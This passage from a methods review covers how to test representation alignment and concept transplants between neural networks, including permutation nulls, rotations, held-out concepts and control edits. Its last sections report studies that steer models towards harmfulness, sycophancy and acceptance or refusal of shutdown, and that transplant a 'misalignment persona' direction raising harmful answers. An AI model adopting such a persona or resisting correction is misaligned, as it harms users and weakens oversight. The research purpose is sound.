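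Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, show how strong this effect can be. They compared 44 vision and language models, adding each model's mean back after fitting a rotation. For every input, they took the offset from one model's vector to the other's, then measured the cosine between the offsets for different inputs. The average cosine was between 0.87 and 0.96, but it was equally high for networks with random weights. Every offset includes the difference between the two models' means, so the offsets agree whatever the networks have learned. For one pair of vision models, the average cosine between offsets was 0.996, while the two models' vectors for the same image had a cosine of only 0.059.

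Their main measure avoids the problem by comparing the step from input $i$ to input $j$ in one model with the same step in the other, which cancels the means. The cosine averaged 0.73 over pairs of language models. It was 0.31 between a vision model and a language model, and close to zero for untrained networks. Untrained networks are a useful extra null here because they show what the architecture and the inputs produce without learning.

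The second feature is common ancestry. If the recipient is a fine-tuned copy of the donor, it already uses nearly the same coordinates, so the right baseline is the identity map, which leaves the donor's vectors unchanged. If the identity map scores 0.95 and the fitted rotation scores 0.97, the rotation adds at most 0.02.

In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) compared two stages of one training run of a very small transformer. McCann trained a sparse autoencoder on one stage's activations, which it rewrites as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, and measured how much of the variation in the other stage's activations it could reproduce. It reproduced between 90 and 95% without any map (the identity map), and between 98 and 99.9% with a fitted rotation. In a larger model, with an early stage and the final one, the explained variance was −0.86 without a map and 0.73 with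 one. (Always guessing the mean would score zero, so −0.86 is worse than that.) Models with a shared origin therefore may not share coordinates, and a team has to run the identity map to find out whether they do.

### From shuffles to a calibrated score

Gröger and colleagues built a general procedure around the permutation null, which works for any similarity score. If the real pairing scores $s_{\text{obs}}$ and $b$ of $K$ shuffles score at least as high, the p-value is

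$$p=\frac{1+b}{K+1}.$$

If 3 of 499 shuffles score at least as high as the real pairing, $p$ is (3 + 1)/(499 + 1), or 0.008. The added 1 counts the real pairing as one of the possible pairings, so $p$ can never be zero.

A p-value gives no idea of the size of the match, so the procedure also rescales the score. For a significance level of 5%, it takes the value $\tau$ that cuts off the top 5% of all the scores, real and shuffled together. For a measure with a maximum of 1, the calibrated score is

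$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\!\left(\frac{s_{\text{obs}}-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

A real score of 0.80 against a threshold of 0.75 becomes 0.20 after calibration. A perfect match stays at 1, and any score that shuffling could easily produce becomes 0. Gröger and colleagues recommend at least 200 shuffles because the calibrated scores were unstable with fewer than 50.

If the two sets of activations are unrelated, the chance of a calibrated score above zero is at most 5%. This guarantee holds for any width, number of items and distribution of the activations. It requires only exchangeability, which means that every pairing of the rows is equally likely when no relationship exists.

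Grouped data break the condition. Suppose the team uses five sentences for each of its fifty nouns. The five vectors for *harbour* resemble one another in both models, but shuffling the sentences individually scatters them. The real pairing then keeps a block structure that the shuffled pairings lack, and it can score higher for that reason alone. Shuffling whole nouns, with each noun's five sentences kept together, fixes this.

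Searching over layers needs a correction too. Researchers rarely know in advance which layer of one model corresponds to which layer of the other, so they often compare all pairs and report the best score. Two models with 32 layers each have 1,024 pairs, and the best of 1,024 chance scores is higher than a typical one. Gröger and colleagues therefore apply one shuffle to all layers of the second model, score every pair of layers and keep the maximum. They repeat this with new shuffles and compare the reported maximum with the shuffled maxima. In their simulations, calibrating each pair separately and then choosing the best still produced inflated scores.

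They then returned to the evidence that vision and language models grow more alike as they become more capable. The test used 1,024 images with captions and 204 pairs of models, whose widths ranged from about a fifth of the number of items to eight times that number. For each measure, they calculated how strongly similarity tracked the language model's capability, as a correlation:

| Measure | Before calibration | After |
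|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared nearest neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the two models' tables of similarities between items, and its unbiased version already corrects for small samples. The last measure is the share of an item's ten nearest neighbours that are the same in both models. Its chance level is $k/(n-1)$ for $k$ neighbours among $n$ items, about 1% here, regardless of the models' width. The Procrustes figure comes from a smaller set of 48 pairs because each shuffle needs a new decomposition.

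All 204 pairs of models scored above chance, on CKA as well as on shared neighbours, and most had the smallest p-value possible with 500 shuffles. Both kinds of measure therefore support the claim that vision and language models have something in common. The whole-space measures gave weaker support to the claim that the models converge with scale. The trend shrank by roughly half for linear CKA and Procrustes, and vanished for unbiased CKA. A correlation of 0.45 is still weak evidence for convergence.

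A match can also beat the shuffles without being useful. One researcher compared Gemma-2B and Qwen2.5-1.5B on 10,000 texts and found a corrected CKA of at most 0.22, which none of 500 shuffles reached. When the researcher used a linear map to transfer simple classifiers from one model to the other, the sports news classifier was right 71% of the time, but the sentiment classifier did no better than guessing.

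### Rotations between nine Pythia models

McCann's main experiment uses Pythia-70m, a language model with 71 million weights and a 512-dimensional residual stream. EleutherAI published nine versions of it, trained from different seeds. An SAE trained on the first version failed on the others, with an average explained variance between −2.11 and 0.75 depending on the layer. After McCann fitted one rotation per pair of models on a single batch of text, the same SAE reached 0.85 to 0.99. McCann concludes that the models learn the same features but store them in coordinates that differ by a random rotation.

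The noise baseline makes the recovery less striking. In *Features of SAEs are universal* (2026), McCann passed random vectors with the same mean and covariance as the real activations through the SAE of the very small model. The SAE reproduced 94 to 98% of their variation, compared with 97.6 to 99.0% for the rotated activations of another small model. An SAE of this kind evidently reconstructs almost anything with the right covariance, so a rotation that merely lined up the directions of highest variance might score nearly as well as one that matched features. McCann uses the baseline to show how badly the SAE fails without a rotation, but it is just as relevant to judging how far the rotated score counts as a success. For Pythia, refitting the rotation on shuffled tokens would show how much of the 0.85 to 0.99 depends on matching the right tokens.

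Another of McCann's measurements is better evidence because it does use the pairs. It tests whether an SAE feature is active on the same tokens in both models. For Pythia, the average correlation was 0.01 to 0.08 without the rotation and 0.25 to 0.44 with it. Random vectors with the right covariance would not produce that increase. The correlations are still well short of 1, so a rotation accounts for only part of the relationship between two models.

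McCann's boldest claim is that the fitted rotations are indistinguishable from uniformly random ones. One argument for it is that their distance from the identity averaged 31.99, close to the $\sqrt{2\cdot512}=32$ predicted for random rotations. But since $\|R-I\|_F^2=2d-2\,\mathrm{tr}(R)$, this match shows only that the trace of $R$ is close to zero.

The other argument compares the eigenvalues of the fitted rotations with those of random ones. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard test for a difference between two samples, gave p-values of about 1.000 in all 56 comparisons. These values are suspiciously high, because the test's usual p-values assume independent observations, while the eigenvalues of a random rotation repel one another and so are spaced more evenly than independent points would be. McCann tested each rotation separately to address this, but the eigenvalues within each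 rotation are also dependent. It would be better to compare the statistic with its values for many random rotations. A shift that moves every coordinate one place along would also pass both tests, because its trace is zero and its eigenvalues are perfectly evenly spaced, so McCann had to exclude such reorderings with a separate measurement.

Even if the rotations really are random, this would not show that the models match. If $X$ and $Y$ were independent noise with no preferred direction, the Procrustes rotation between them would also be uniformly random. Models with the same features in unrelated coordinates and models with nothing in common both produce random rotations, so only scores that depend on the pairing can tell them apart.

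The paper also reports that dictionary entries from the SAEs of different Pythia versions match with an average cosine of 0.91 to 0.93 without any rotation, which is hard to reconcile with the models' coordinates differing by a random rotation. If they did, the dictionaries should differ by the same rotation, and an entry's best match among 4,096 random directions in 512 dimensions would have a cosine of only about 0.16. The high cosines could arise if all the SAEs began from the same random dictionary and moved little in training, because their entries would then match regardless of what the models had learned. Training the SAEs from different starting points would test this.

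McCann, an independent researcher and the paper's only author, asks readers to scrutinise the claim about random rotations in particular. The code is public and runs in about nine hours on one consumer graphics card, so others can check the claim with little compute. McCann would consider the account refuted if, for some pair of large models, the SAE did no better with the rotation than without it. That test is too easy to pass, because the explained variance without a rotation is often negative, and a map that only matched covariances would improve on that. A more serious test would require the rotation to beat matched noise and shuffled tokens.

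### Maps that can stretch

Many teams use maps that can do more than rotate. A full linear map has $d^2$ adjustable numbers, about twice as many as a rotation, and when there are fewer items than dimensions it can map almost any set of donor vectors exactly onto any set of recipient vectors. It then scores 1 on those items for every pairing, so shuffling the pairs cannot distinguish a real alignment from chance.

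With plenty of data, flexible maps still give higher scores. Shang and colleagues tested this on artificial data for which they had set the true correlation between the two sides themselves, at values from 0.1 to 0.9. They fitted four kinds of map on 50,000 points in 64 dimensions and scored them on other points. The average errors were:

| Map | Average score minus true correlation |
|---|---|
| Rotation | −0.004 |
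| Rotation and one overall scale | −0.004 |
| Rotation and a scale for each dimension | +0.038 |
| Full linear | +0.063 |

The excess was largest for weak relationships. The full linear map scored 0.40 at a true correlation of 0.3, and 0.91 at 0.9. The test points were new, so ordinary overfitting is an unlikely cause. A map that can stretch may give more weight to the dimensions on which the two sides happen to agree, which would raise the cosine above the average agreement.

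A flexible map can suit a transplant, where the team may want the map that makes best use of the dimensions the models share. But the same pair of models can score 0.40 with a linear map and 0.30 with a rotation, so a claim that one pair is more alike than another needs scores from the same kind of map for both.

The number of dimensions matters in the same way. Shang and colleagues reduced every model to 20, 100 or 500 dimensions before fitting, and their main measure for pairs of vision models fell from 0.69 at 20 dimensions to 0.61 at 100 and 0.45 at 500. A team that tries several settings should recompute the null for each one. As with a search over layers, it should also select the best setting for each shuffle of the data, just as it does for the real data.

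### Shapes that random concepts also form

Some claims about geometry concern how concepts are arranged inside a single model. Researchers studying Gemma-2B had reported that the vector for a broad concept such as "animal" is at a right angle to the step from "animal" to "mammal", and that the members of a category form a polytope, a solid with flat faces and sharp corners. Such patterns would be useful for planning a transplant because they suggest an orderly way of representing concepts that two models could share.

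Critics then ran the same code on five nonsense categories, each containing about a hundred unrelated objects, and found the same right angles and polytopes. The patterns also appeared when they replaced the model's learned output vectors with random numbers. Even "joy" and "sadness" were perpendicular, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions.

The high number of dimensions explains most of this. Two random directions in Gemma-2B's 2,048 dimensions have a cosine of about 0.02, which looks like a right angle on a plot. The original analysis also whitened the vectors, rescaling the space so that the variance was equal in every direction, which makes a set of vectors more nearly perpendicular. The polytopes also arise almost automatically, because in so many dimensions a random point hardly ever falls inside the solid formed by a modest number of others, so nearly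 every point is a corner.

Averaging can produce a right angle by itself. Take $k$ perpendicular vectors of length 1, standing for unrelated concepts, and call their average $p$ the "parent". For any child $c$,

$$p\cdot(c-p)=p\cdot c-p\cdot p=\frac1k-\frac1k=0.$$

The step from parent to child is exactly perpendicular to the parent, whatever the concepts are. The same construction makes the cosine between child and parent positive, and the cosine between the steps to two different children negative. With four children, these cosines are 0.50 and −0.33.

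Shang and colleagues report this pattern for real concepts, with values of 0.00, 0.72 and −0.30. As a control, they replaced the parent with a random unrelated concept, and the cosine changed from 0.00 to −0.71, which is the value this measure gives for any two perpendicular vectors of equal length. The control shows that a parent is related to its children in a way that an arbitrary concept is not, but an average of unrelated concepts would also be related in this way to the concepts that went into it. Their concept vectors are averages over the members of a class, so where a parent's members overlap with its children's, part of the pattern may come from the averaging. A stricter control would use an invented parent, made by averaging concepts from different branches of the hierarchy.

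Their comparison between models does not depend on this pattern. It tests whether the step from "dog" to "cat" points the same way in both models, and perpendicular vectors alone give no reason to expect the two to agree on items outside the fit.

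## Holding out concepts the fit has not seen

Agreement on items outside the fit is good evidence for a map only if those items are new concepts. Suppose a team fits a map on fifty nouns, including *harbour*, and then tests the transplanted harbour vector on a hundred new story prompts. The prompts are new, but the map produces the same harbour vector for all of them, and the fit already used the correct answer, the recipient's own harbour vector. A lookup table that stored the recipient's vector for each of the fifty nouns would pass the test just as well.

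New prompts show whether the vector works in more than one setting, but not whether the map works for concepts beyond its fifty nouns. To test that, the team needs a concept like *desert*, which has no entry in the lookup table.

### Sixty concepts in three groups

The team starts again with 60 concepts and, before fitting anything, assigns 40 to fitting the map, 10 to choosing the settings (the validation set) and 10 to the final test. It splits by concept, so every sentence about harbours goes into the same group.

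Near-synonyms have to stay together too. Suppose *port* is in the fitting group and *harbour* is in the test group, and their vectors have a cosine of 0.8 in both models. A map that sends *port* to the right place, but sends all directions orthogonal to it in random directions, still scores about 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 on *harbour*. The team can find near-synonyms in WordNet or with word vectors from a third model, and assign each cluster of them to a single group. A harder split leaves an entire category out of the fitting group, such as all places by the sea.

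Next the team fits maps at every layer on the 40 concepts, with several levels of regularisation, a penalty that keeps a map from following its training pairs too closely. It tries each combination of layer, steering strength and penalty on the ten validation concepts and keeps the best. It can't use the fit to the training concepts to choose, because with so few of them a map can fit even noise almost perfectly. The team may then refit the map on all fifty concepts at the chosen settings. It opens the test set only after that, and reports the result whether good or bad. If the team tries another layer because the result was disappointing, the ten test concepts have become validation concepts, and the next test needs new ones.

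With so few concepts, it is tempting to skip the validation set and pick the layer that does best on the test concepts. Suppose the recipient has 24 layers and the transplant is useless: at every layer it passes on 20% of concepts, purely by luck. If the layers pass and fail independently, the average results are:

| How the team picks the setting | Test concepts passed, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| One layer, fixed in advance | 2.0 |
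| Best of 24 layers on the validation concepts | 2.0 |
| Best of 24 layers on the test concepts | 4.7 |
| Best of 24 layers and 5 strengths on the test concepts | 5.6 |

Choosing on the validation concepts inflates the validation score in the same way, but the test score stays unbiased. Neighbouring layers usually give similar results, so the real inflation would be smaller than in the table. Even without a leak, ten concepts give only a rough estimate.

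Other leaks are harder to notice. Anything the program computes from data is part of the fit, including the mean it subtracts and the dimensions it keeps. If the team computes these from all sixty concepts, the test concepts have already influenced the map.

### What forty concepts leave undetermined

Forty concepts are far too few to determine a rotation in 4,000 dimensions. The best rotation maximises $\sum_i z_{ii}\sigma_i$, where the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of $X^\top Y$. After centring, $n$ points span at most $r=n-1$ dimensions, so at most $r$ of these values are above zero. The other terms are zero whatever the rotation does there. Every orthogonal matrix $O$ of size $d-r$ therefore gives an equally good fit:

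$$Q=U\begin{pmatrix}I_r&0\\0&O\end{pmatrix}V^\top.$$

With 40 concepts, $r$ is 39 and $O$ accounts for 7,842,780 of the rotation's roughly eight million adjustable numbers, so the data determine only about 2% of them. The program still returns a complete matrix, and its decomposition routine fills in the undetermined part arbitrarily.

This limits what a held-out test can show. Let $f$ be the share of a test vector's squared length that lies in the space the fitted concepts span. Even if the two models match perfectly up to a rotation, the map carries only that part correctly, so the expected cosine with the recipient's own vector is about $f$. For a direction unrelated to the forty concepts, $f$ would be about 39/4,000, or 1%. Real concept vectors overlap more than that, and the team can compute $f$ for each test concept in advance. If *desert* has an $f$ of 0.3 and its transplant fails,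 the small fit is the likely cause, so the failure is weak evidence that the models differ.

Adding more sentences about the same forty concepts helps less than one might expect, because they vary in wording and grammar but perhaps not in the direction that sets deserts apart. A long list of ordinary words that excludes the test concepts and their synonyms covers more of the space.

The team can also check whether the undetermined part matters. It draws $O$ at random many times and repeats the test with each completed rotation. This function returns one such rotation for centred data:

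```python
def complete(X, Y, r, rng):
    U, _, Vt = np.linalg.svd(X.T @ Y)
    k = len(U) - r
    O, _ = np.linalg.qr(rng.standard_normal((k, k)))
    return U[:, :r] @ Vt[:r] + U[:, r:] @ O @ Vt[r:]
```

If the results vary widely from draw to draw, the success or failure of any one rotation was partly an accident of the software.

Truong and Phan (2026), in *Beyond Coordinate Gauge*, built this check into a protocol for comparing networks. They trained five small networks on MNIST's handwritten digits until the activations for each digit bunched tightly around a single point. For each pair of networks, they used a calibration set of images to fit a rotation between the two 512-dimensional last hidden layers. They then used the rotation to carry the donor's classifier, the final step that turns activations into a score for each digit, into the recipient's coordinates. They kept 2,000 other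 images for evaluation.

Random completions of the rotation made no measurable difference to the scores on those images. This is because the activations in the three networks that Truong and Phan examined occupied only 45 to 50 of the 512 dimensions, and new images stayed within those same dimensions. A language model processing varied text uses many more directions, so a team working with one can't assume that the undetermined part of the rotation is harmless.

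The carried-over classifier still had an error of 12 to 19% on the held-out images, depending on the pair. Fresh calibration sets barely changed this, so the error reflects a difference between the networks. To test whether the error was characteristic of the donor, Truong and Phan summarised each carried-over classifier by its average scores for each digit. They made one summary from 1,000 of the held-out images and matched it against summaries from the other 1,000. They identified the right donor out of four in all 20 pairs. The p-value was 1/120, or 0.008, the lowest possible with five networks.

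In Truong and Phan's first version, the program subtracted an average summary to remove what the recipient contributed, but it computed that average partly from the summary it was about to test. They corrected this leak and reran everything. The distance from each summary to its correct match rose from at most 0.0001 to between 0.004 and 0.028, so the earlier near-perfect matches had been an artefact. Only the rerun could establish that the main result held. All 20 identifications survived, and the smallest margin over the wrong donors fell only from 0.884 to 0.862.

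The protocol splits the data by image, and all ten digits appear in every group, so it doesn't test whether a rotation fitted on nine digits would work on the tenth. Truong and Phan also say that they only detected a donor's signature and did not transplant anything.

### Tests on new concepts

In *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) fitted a linear map between two chat models on texts about one concept, then tested whether it could transfer the steering vector of another concept from one model to the other. They used eleven concepts, including sycophancy, refusal, harmfulness and fear, and three models of 7 to 8 billion weights.

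Huang and colleagues conclude that the map generalises across concepts. They report that it failed to push the recipient towards the intended concept in only 17 of 216 cases, compared with 4 of 216 for a map fitted on the concept's own texts. The scores in the paper support a weaker claim. They allow 108 comparisons with the unsteered recipient, and the steered model did worse in 22 of them with another concept's map and in 10 with the concept's own:

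| Result | Own map | Another concept's map |
|---|---|---|
| Worse than unsteered: probability of the concept's option, seven concepts | 4 of 42 | 4 of 42 |
| Worse than unsteered: rating of written answers, same seven concepts | 6 of 42 | 16 of 42 |
| Worse than unsteered: four other concepts, various measures | 0 of 24 | 2 of 24 |
| Harmful answers, average over six pairs of models | 94% | 51% |

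Switching to another concept's map did not change the count on multiple-choice probabilities, but it did cause losses in the text the recipient wrote. Some of the failures amount to no effect, such as a rating of 3.02 instead of 3.04 out of 10. The drop in harmful answers is much larger, although the resulting 51% is still far above the unsteered models' 0 to 4%. A map fitted on one concept evidently transfers much of another but also loses much of it.

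The small amount of data used for each fit may explain part of the loss. Each concept had 128 to 1,000 items, while the models have roughly 3,600 to 4,100 dimensions. Huang and colleagues used a least-squares solution that sends everything outside the span of the fitted texts to zero, so it removed any part of the harmfulness vector that the other concept's texts did not cover. Fitting one map on the ten other concepts together would show how much of the loss comes from narrow data.

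Two features of the design make the test easier than it looks. The list of concepts includes both willingness to be corrected and acceptance of being switched off, which overlap in meaning, so a map fitted on one is already partly fitted to the other. Huang and colleagues also chose the steering strength by hand for four of the concepts, including harmfulness, and describe no validation set for the choice.

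Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, avoided fitting a map at all. They measured how a word's activation moves when the prompt changes from a neutral one to one about, say, the word's sensory properties. They split about 1,000 words 80/20 and predicted this movement for the held-out words in a target model. For a held-out word $w$, the prediction is a weighted average of the movements $\phi(w_j)$ of the training words in the target:

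$$\hat\phi(w)=\frac{\sum_j s_j\,\phi(w_j)}{\sum_j |s_j|}.$$

The weight $s_j$ is the cosine between the movements of $w$ and $w_j$ in the source model. If *harbour* moves much like *beach* in the source, the method predicts that it will do the same in the target. With Qwen2.5-7B as the source and three targets from other families, the predictions matched the size and direction of the true movements better than chance at all three depths tested. Shuffled weights and random vectors scored near zero. Hu and colleagues give these results only as a bar chart, so the strength of the match is hard to judge.

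They removed the average movement of the training words before comparing directions, so a shift that all words share does not raise the method's score. But they assigned words to the training and test sets individually and describe no step to keep synonyms in the same set. A method that works by finding similar words benefits if *port* is among the training words when *harbour* is in the test. A useful extra baseline would take the weights from ordinary word vectors, to show whether the source model contributes anything beyond general similarity of meaning.

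Shang and colleagues fitted a rotation on one part of their data and scored it on the rest. For steps between whole concepts, such as from "cat" to "dog", the average cosine was 0.91 between language models and 0.49 between a vision model and a language model. Their concepts come from ImageNet-22K, a collection of labelled images with many closely related categories. Holding out a complete branch, such as all animals, would show how much of the 0.91 depends on having fitted the rotation on closely related concepts.

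These cosines don't show that a recipient can use a map's output. In a separate experiment, Shang and colleagues improved CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, by importing information from another model's activations. That experiment measured a gain in capability, whereas Huang and colleagues tested whether a map fitted on one concept can steer a recipient towards a different concept.

### Tests on new questions

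Two studies from 2026 tested the recipient model on harder tasks, but they held out questions and texts and did not try to separate the concepts used for fitting from those used for testing. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Ventriloquist LLMs* (earlier titled *Characterizing Linear Alignment Across Language Models*), mapped one model's final activations into another's space and used the second model's output step to choose the next token. They fitted the map on 4,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, which gave about 1.55 million pairs of tokens. This is far more than the number of dimensions in the models, so a shortage of data is not a concern.

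On 100 new questions, Qwen2.5-7B using Llama-3-8B's output step got 68% right. Qwen alone got 70% and Llama alone 58%, so the combination kept nearly all of Qwen's accuracy. Llama using Qwen's output step got 48%. For open-ended text, success depended heavily on whether the two models split text into the same tokens. Across 23 pairs of larger models, the token match rate had a 0.90 correlation with output quality.

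Gorbett and Jana also fitted maps between text-embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector, on Wikipedia articles and film reviews. They then applied classifiers for other tasks to the mapped vectors. Accuracy on news topics was 71 to 86%, compared with 92 to 93% on the target model's own vectors. On DBpedia, which sorts encyclopedia entries into types, accuracy was 54 to 80%, compared with 99%. This comes closer to a test on new concepts, although Wikipedia covers most of the same subjects.

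When the researchers moved the map to a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way up the network, accuracy on the exam fell to zero. They conclude that the models are compatible only in the last one or two layers. That may be too strong, because the paper describes reading the mapped activations out through the output step. If this skipped the recipient's remaining layers, the recipient's own middle-layer activations might have failed as well, and the comparison doesn't include that control.

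The clearest failure comes from Zhang and Xin (2026), in *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*. They tested whether activations from Pythia-160M could help the larger Pythia-410M answer questions that require combining several facts from a passage. Both models read the passage. They fixed the layer beforehand, about two-thirds of the way up, and froze a test set of 396 questions. The output of their linear map had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 with Pythia-410M's activations.

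| What happens at the chosen layer | Answers containing the right word or phrase |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.8% |
| Receiver's own activations put back | 8.8% |
| Small addition of mapped activations | 9.3% |
| Mapped activations replace the receiver's | 0.3% |
| The same, rescaled to the normal length | 0.8% |

The gain from the small addition is within the noise, with a 95% interval of −0.4 to +1.3 points. Replacing the activations eliminated nearly all the right answers. This was partly because the mapped vectors were about 80 times too short, but rescaling them raised the number of right answers only from one to three. Accuracy can drop sharply even when the cosine is 0.97. Much of that similarity may come from the shared mean, while an answer depends on the small part that differs from question to question.

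The failure to improve the answers is less informative than the damage. Passing on the smaller model's information as ordinary text didn't help either (8.3%), so that information may not have been useful. The small addition was also very weak, with a scale of 0.01. Zhang and Xin limit the result to one pair of weak models, one task and one layer.

The positive and negative results mostly concern different tasks. Steering adds one direction and leaves the recipient's own computation running, so a map can be wrong about most directions and still work for that one. Zhang and Xin's replacement required the map to be accurate for everything the later layers use, at every token in the prompt. In Gorbett and Jana's successful runs, the mapped activations passed through at most about one more layer, so errors had little chance to grow.

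Gorbett and Jana found no usable match in the middle layers, but Huang and colleagues steered successfully there, at layer 13 in the Llama models and 18 in Qwen for most concepts. The difference in task could explain this discrepancy too, but the models, the data and the size of the fits also differed. A direct comparison would fit one map between one pair of models, without the test concepts, and use it both to steer the recipient and to replace its activations at the same layer.

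## Control edits for a transplant or a localised edit

Suppose the harbour team's map passes its held-out test. When the team adds the transplanted *desert* vector, the judge finds sand in 40% of the recipient's stories, compared with 5% without it. The vector may carry the concept of a desert, or it may just disturb the recipient enough to make its stories stranger, and some strange stories have sand in them. The team needs control edits to tell these two explanations apart.

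### What each control excludes

| Control | Explanation that becomes unlikely if the real edit does much better |
|---|---|
| Random direction of equal length | Any push of this size has the effect |
| Another real concept, sent through the same map | Any meaningful direction has the effect |
| Concept vector computed from texts with shuffled labels | Any difference between two groups of these texts has the effect |
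| The same kind of edit at random layers or heads | The location makes no difference |
| Donor vector without the alignment map | The map contributes nothing |
| The same analysis on an untrained network | The method gives such results for any network |

A random direction is usually the easiest of these controls to beat. Activations vary mostly along a few directions, and a random vector has almost no component along them. Suppose one direction carries 30% of the variance in a 4,000-dimensional space. On average, a random vector has only 1/4,000 of its squared length along that direction, so the control hardly tests what a push along it would do.

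Shuffling the labels gives a harder control. If the team made its vector from $m$ texts about deserts and $m$ others, shuffling leaves a random difference between the two averages, with covariance $\frac{2}{m}\Sigma$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations. The shuffled vector therefore tends to lie along the directions in which the activations vary most, and in this example about a fifth of its squared length is along the dominant one. Averaging also makes it much shorter than the real vector, so the team has to scale it up to the same length before using it.

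An unrelated concept should go through the same map as the real one, because a linear map can favour certain directions in the recipient whatever vector goes in. With ten held-out concepts, the team can add each vector in turn and have the judge check the stories for all ten concepts. The transplants are specific if the scores are high only where the vector and the concept match. A single unrelated concept is a poor substitute, since the team might choose one, such as *glacier*, that keeps sand out of the stories.

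Adding the donor's vector to the recipient without the map tests the identity-map baseline on behaviour. The unmapped vector should do no better than a random one in an unrelated recipient of the same width, but it may work well if the two models share an ancestor.

### Matching the size and place of an edit

A control edit should change the model as much as the real edit does. When both edits add a vector at the same layer, giving the vectors equal length is a reasonable match. When the edits are at different layers, the team should match the ratio of vector length to activation length, because residual stream activations usually get longer with depth. A vector of length 50 is a larger relative change to activations of length 100 than to activations of length 400.

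Matching a control to the real edit by length also doesn't work when the edit removes a direction. Such an edit subtracts each activation's component along the direction, and for a random direction in 4,000 dimensions that component is tiny. Removing it changes almost nothing, so nearly any real direction will appear to matter more. A better control removes random directions along which activations vary about as much as they do along the real one.

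The same problem arises with features of a sparse autoencoder. If a feature is active on 5% of tokens, switching it off affects about ten tokens in a 200-token story. A randomly chosen feature may be active on one token in 10,000, and switching it off leaves 98% of the stories unchanged. The control features should therefore match the feature being tested in how often and how strongly they are active.

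Control heads should come from the same layers as the attention heads under test (heads are the parallel units that make up a layer's attention). In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) trained a small model to retrieve a code word from earlier in a text. Removing four heads in the first layer cut its accuracy from 84.3% to 15.1%, while removing four others from that layer left it at 84.7%. Removing all 32 heads in the last two layers left it at 82.6%. Random heads from those two layers would have been a useless control, because removing any set of them would have had little effect.

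Xu then trained the same architecture from another seed and removed the heads with the same numbers as the four in the first model. Accuracy fell from 52.6% to 25.1%, slightly lower than after removing the heads Xu had identified in the second model (27.3%). Xu concludes that both models use these four heads. But head numbers are arbitrary in separately trained networks, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if heads with the same numbers played the same role in both. The random control heads for the second model were in the last two layers, whereas the four heads are in the first. Perhaps removing any four heads in the first layer would have lowered accuracy as much.

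A control for a weight edit needs to alter the same number of parts by the same amount. *Spectral Surgery* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) edits LoRA adapters, which are small trained weight changes that fit a model to a task. The method splits each change into 16 components, uses 128 examples to estimate which components matter most, and strengthens or weakens them accordingly. The control applies the same scaling factors to the same number of components, chosen at random.

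The random edit beat the unedited adapter in five of eight combinations of model and benchmark. On an instruction-following test, it raised Qwen3-8B's score from 59.0% to 59.7%, while the three guided methods lowered it to between 17.3% and 55.2%. A small gain over the unedited model is therefore weak evidence that the guidance works.

The largest gain was on commonsense questions, where one guided method raised Llama-3.1-8B from 74.0% to 78.4% and the random edit reached only 74.3%. But the random edit is not a matched control for that method, which gives every component its own scaling factor. A matched control would shuffle those factors among the components. The random edit does match another guided method in the number of components edited and the factors used. That method beat the random edit in two of the eight combinations, tied in two and did worse in four. Even this match is imperfect,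 because strengthening a large component by 20% changes the weights more than strengthening a small one by 20%.

### The random floor of a persona transplant

In *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) combined several of these controls. They studied Qwen2.5 models that gave harmful answers to ordinary questions after fine-tuning on narrow harmful data. They subtracted the average activations on acceptable answers from the average on harmful ones, and called the result a persona direction. They then added this direction, without an alignment map, to another Qwen2.5 model that shared only its pretraining with the donor.

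A judge model rated the answers to eight open questions. Drake and Eberstadt report the share of all answers that were both coherent and misaligned with human values:

| Added to the recipient | Number of answers | Misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2,000 | 0.55% |
| Random direction of equal length | 2,000 | 0.90% |
| Sentiment direction of equal length | 800 | 0.38% |
| Persona direction | 2,000 | 3.55% |

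The persona direction produced 71 misaligned answers and the random direction 18. Sampling chance can't plausibly explain the difference. Drake and Eberstadt then repeated the transplant with persona directions from three more fine-tuning runs, with 800 answers each. On average, 2.83 ± 0.26% of the answers were misaligned, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. They left out a fourth run because its model gave too few misaligned answers to define a direction, so the result applies to donors that clearly have the behaviour.

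The ± 0.26 describes the spread between donors. Judging the floor also requires the spread between random directions, and so the number of directions behind the 1.1%. That figure is an average over three seeds, so it rests on three random directions if each seed had its own, or one if they shared it. By the rank formula used for shuffled pairings, a real edit that beats all $K$ random draws has a p-value of $1/(K+1)$. With three draws the p-value can't fall below 0.25, and reaching 0.05 takes 19 draws.

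Generating more answers with the same random direction doesn't help with this. Suppose the true rates of different random directions have a standard deviation of $\tau$ around an average $p$. With $K$ directions and $n$ answers for each, the variance of the estimated floor is approximately

$$\frac{\tau^2}{K}+\frac{p(1-p)}{Kn}.$$

Only using more directions reduces the first term. If $p$ is 1.1% and $\tau$ is one percentage point, 2,000 answers from one direction give a standard error of about 1.0 point. Spreading the same 2,000 answers over 20 directions lowers it to about 0.3 points and takes hardly any extra work.

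The persona effect is probably real, because it recurred with several donors and a real but unrelated direction didn't produce it. It is less certain how far the effect exceeds what an unusual random direction could produce.

Another of their experiments shows that pushing in a random direction can itself have an effect. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on bad medical advice while pushing its activations away from the persona direction. This unexpectedly raised the share of misaligned answers from 24.2% to 49.7%, averaged over three seeds. Here they did draw a new random direction for each seed, and pushing along these gave rates of 15.5% to 19.4%, none higher than the same seed's rate without a push. If they had compared only with the unpushed model, they would have missed that a random push of this size tends, if anything, to lower the rate.

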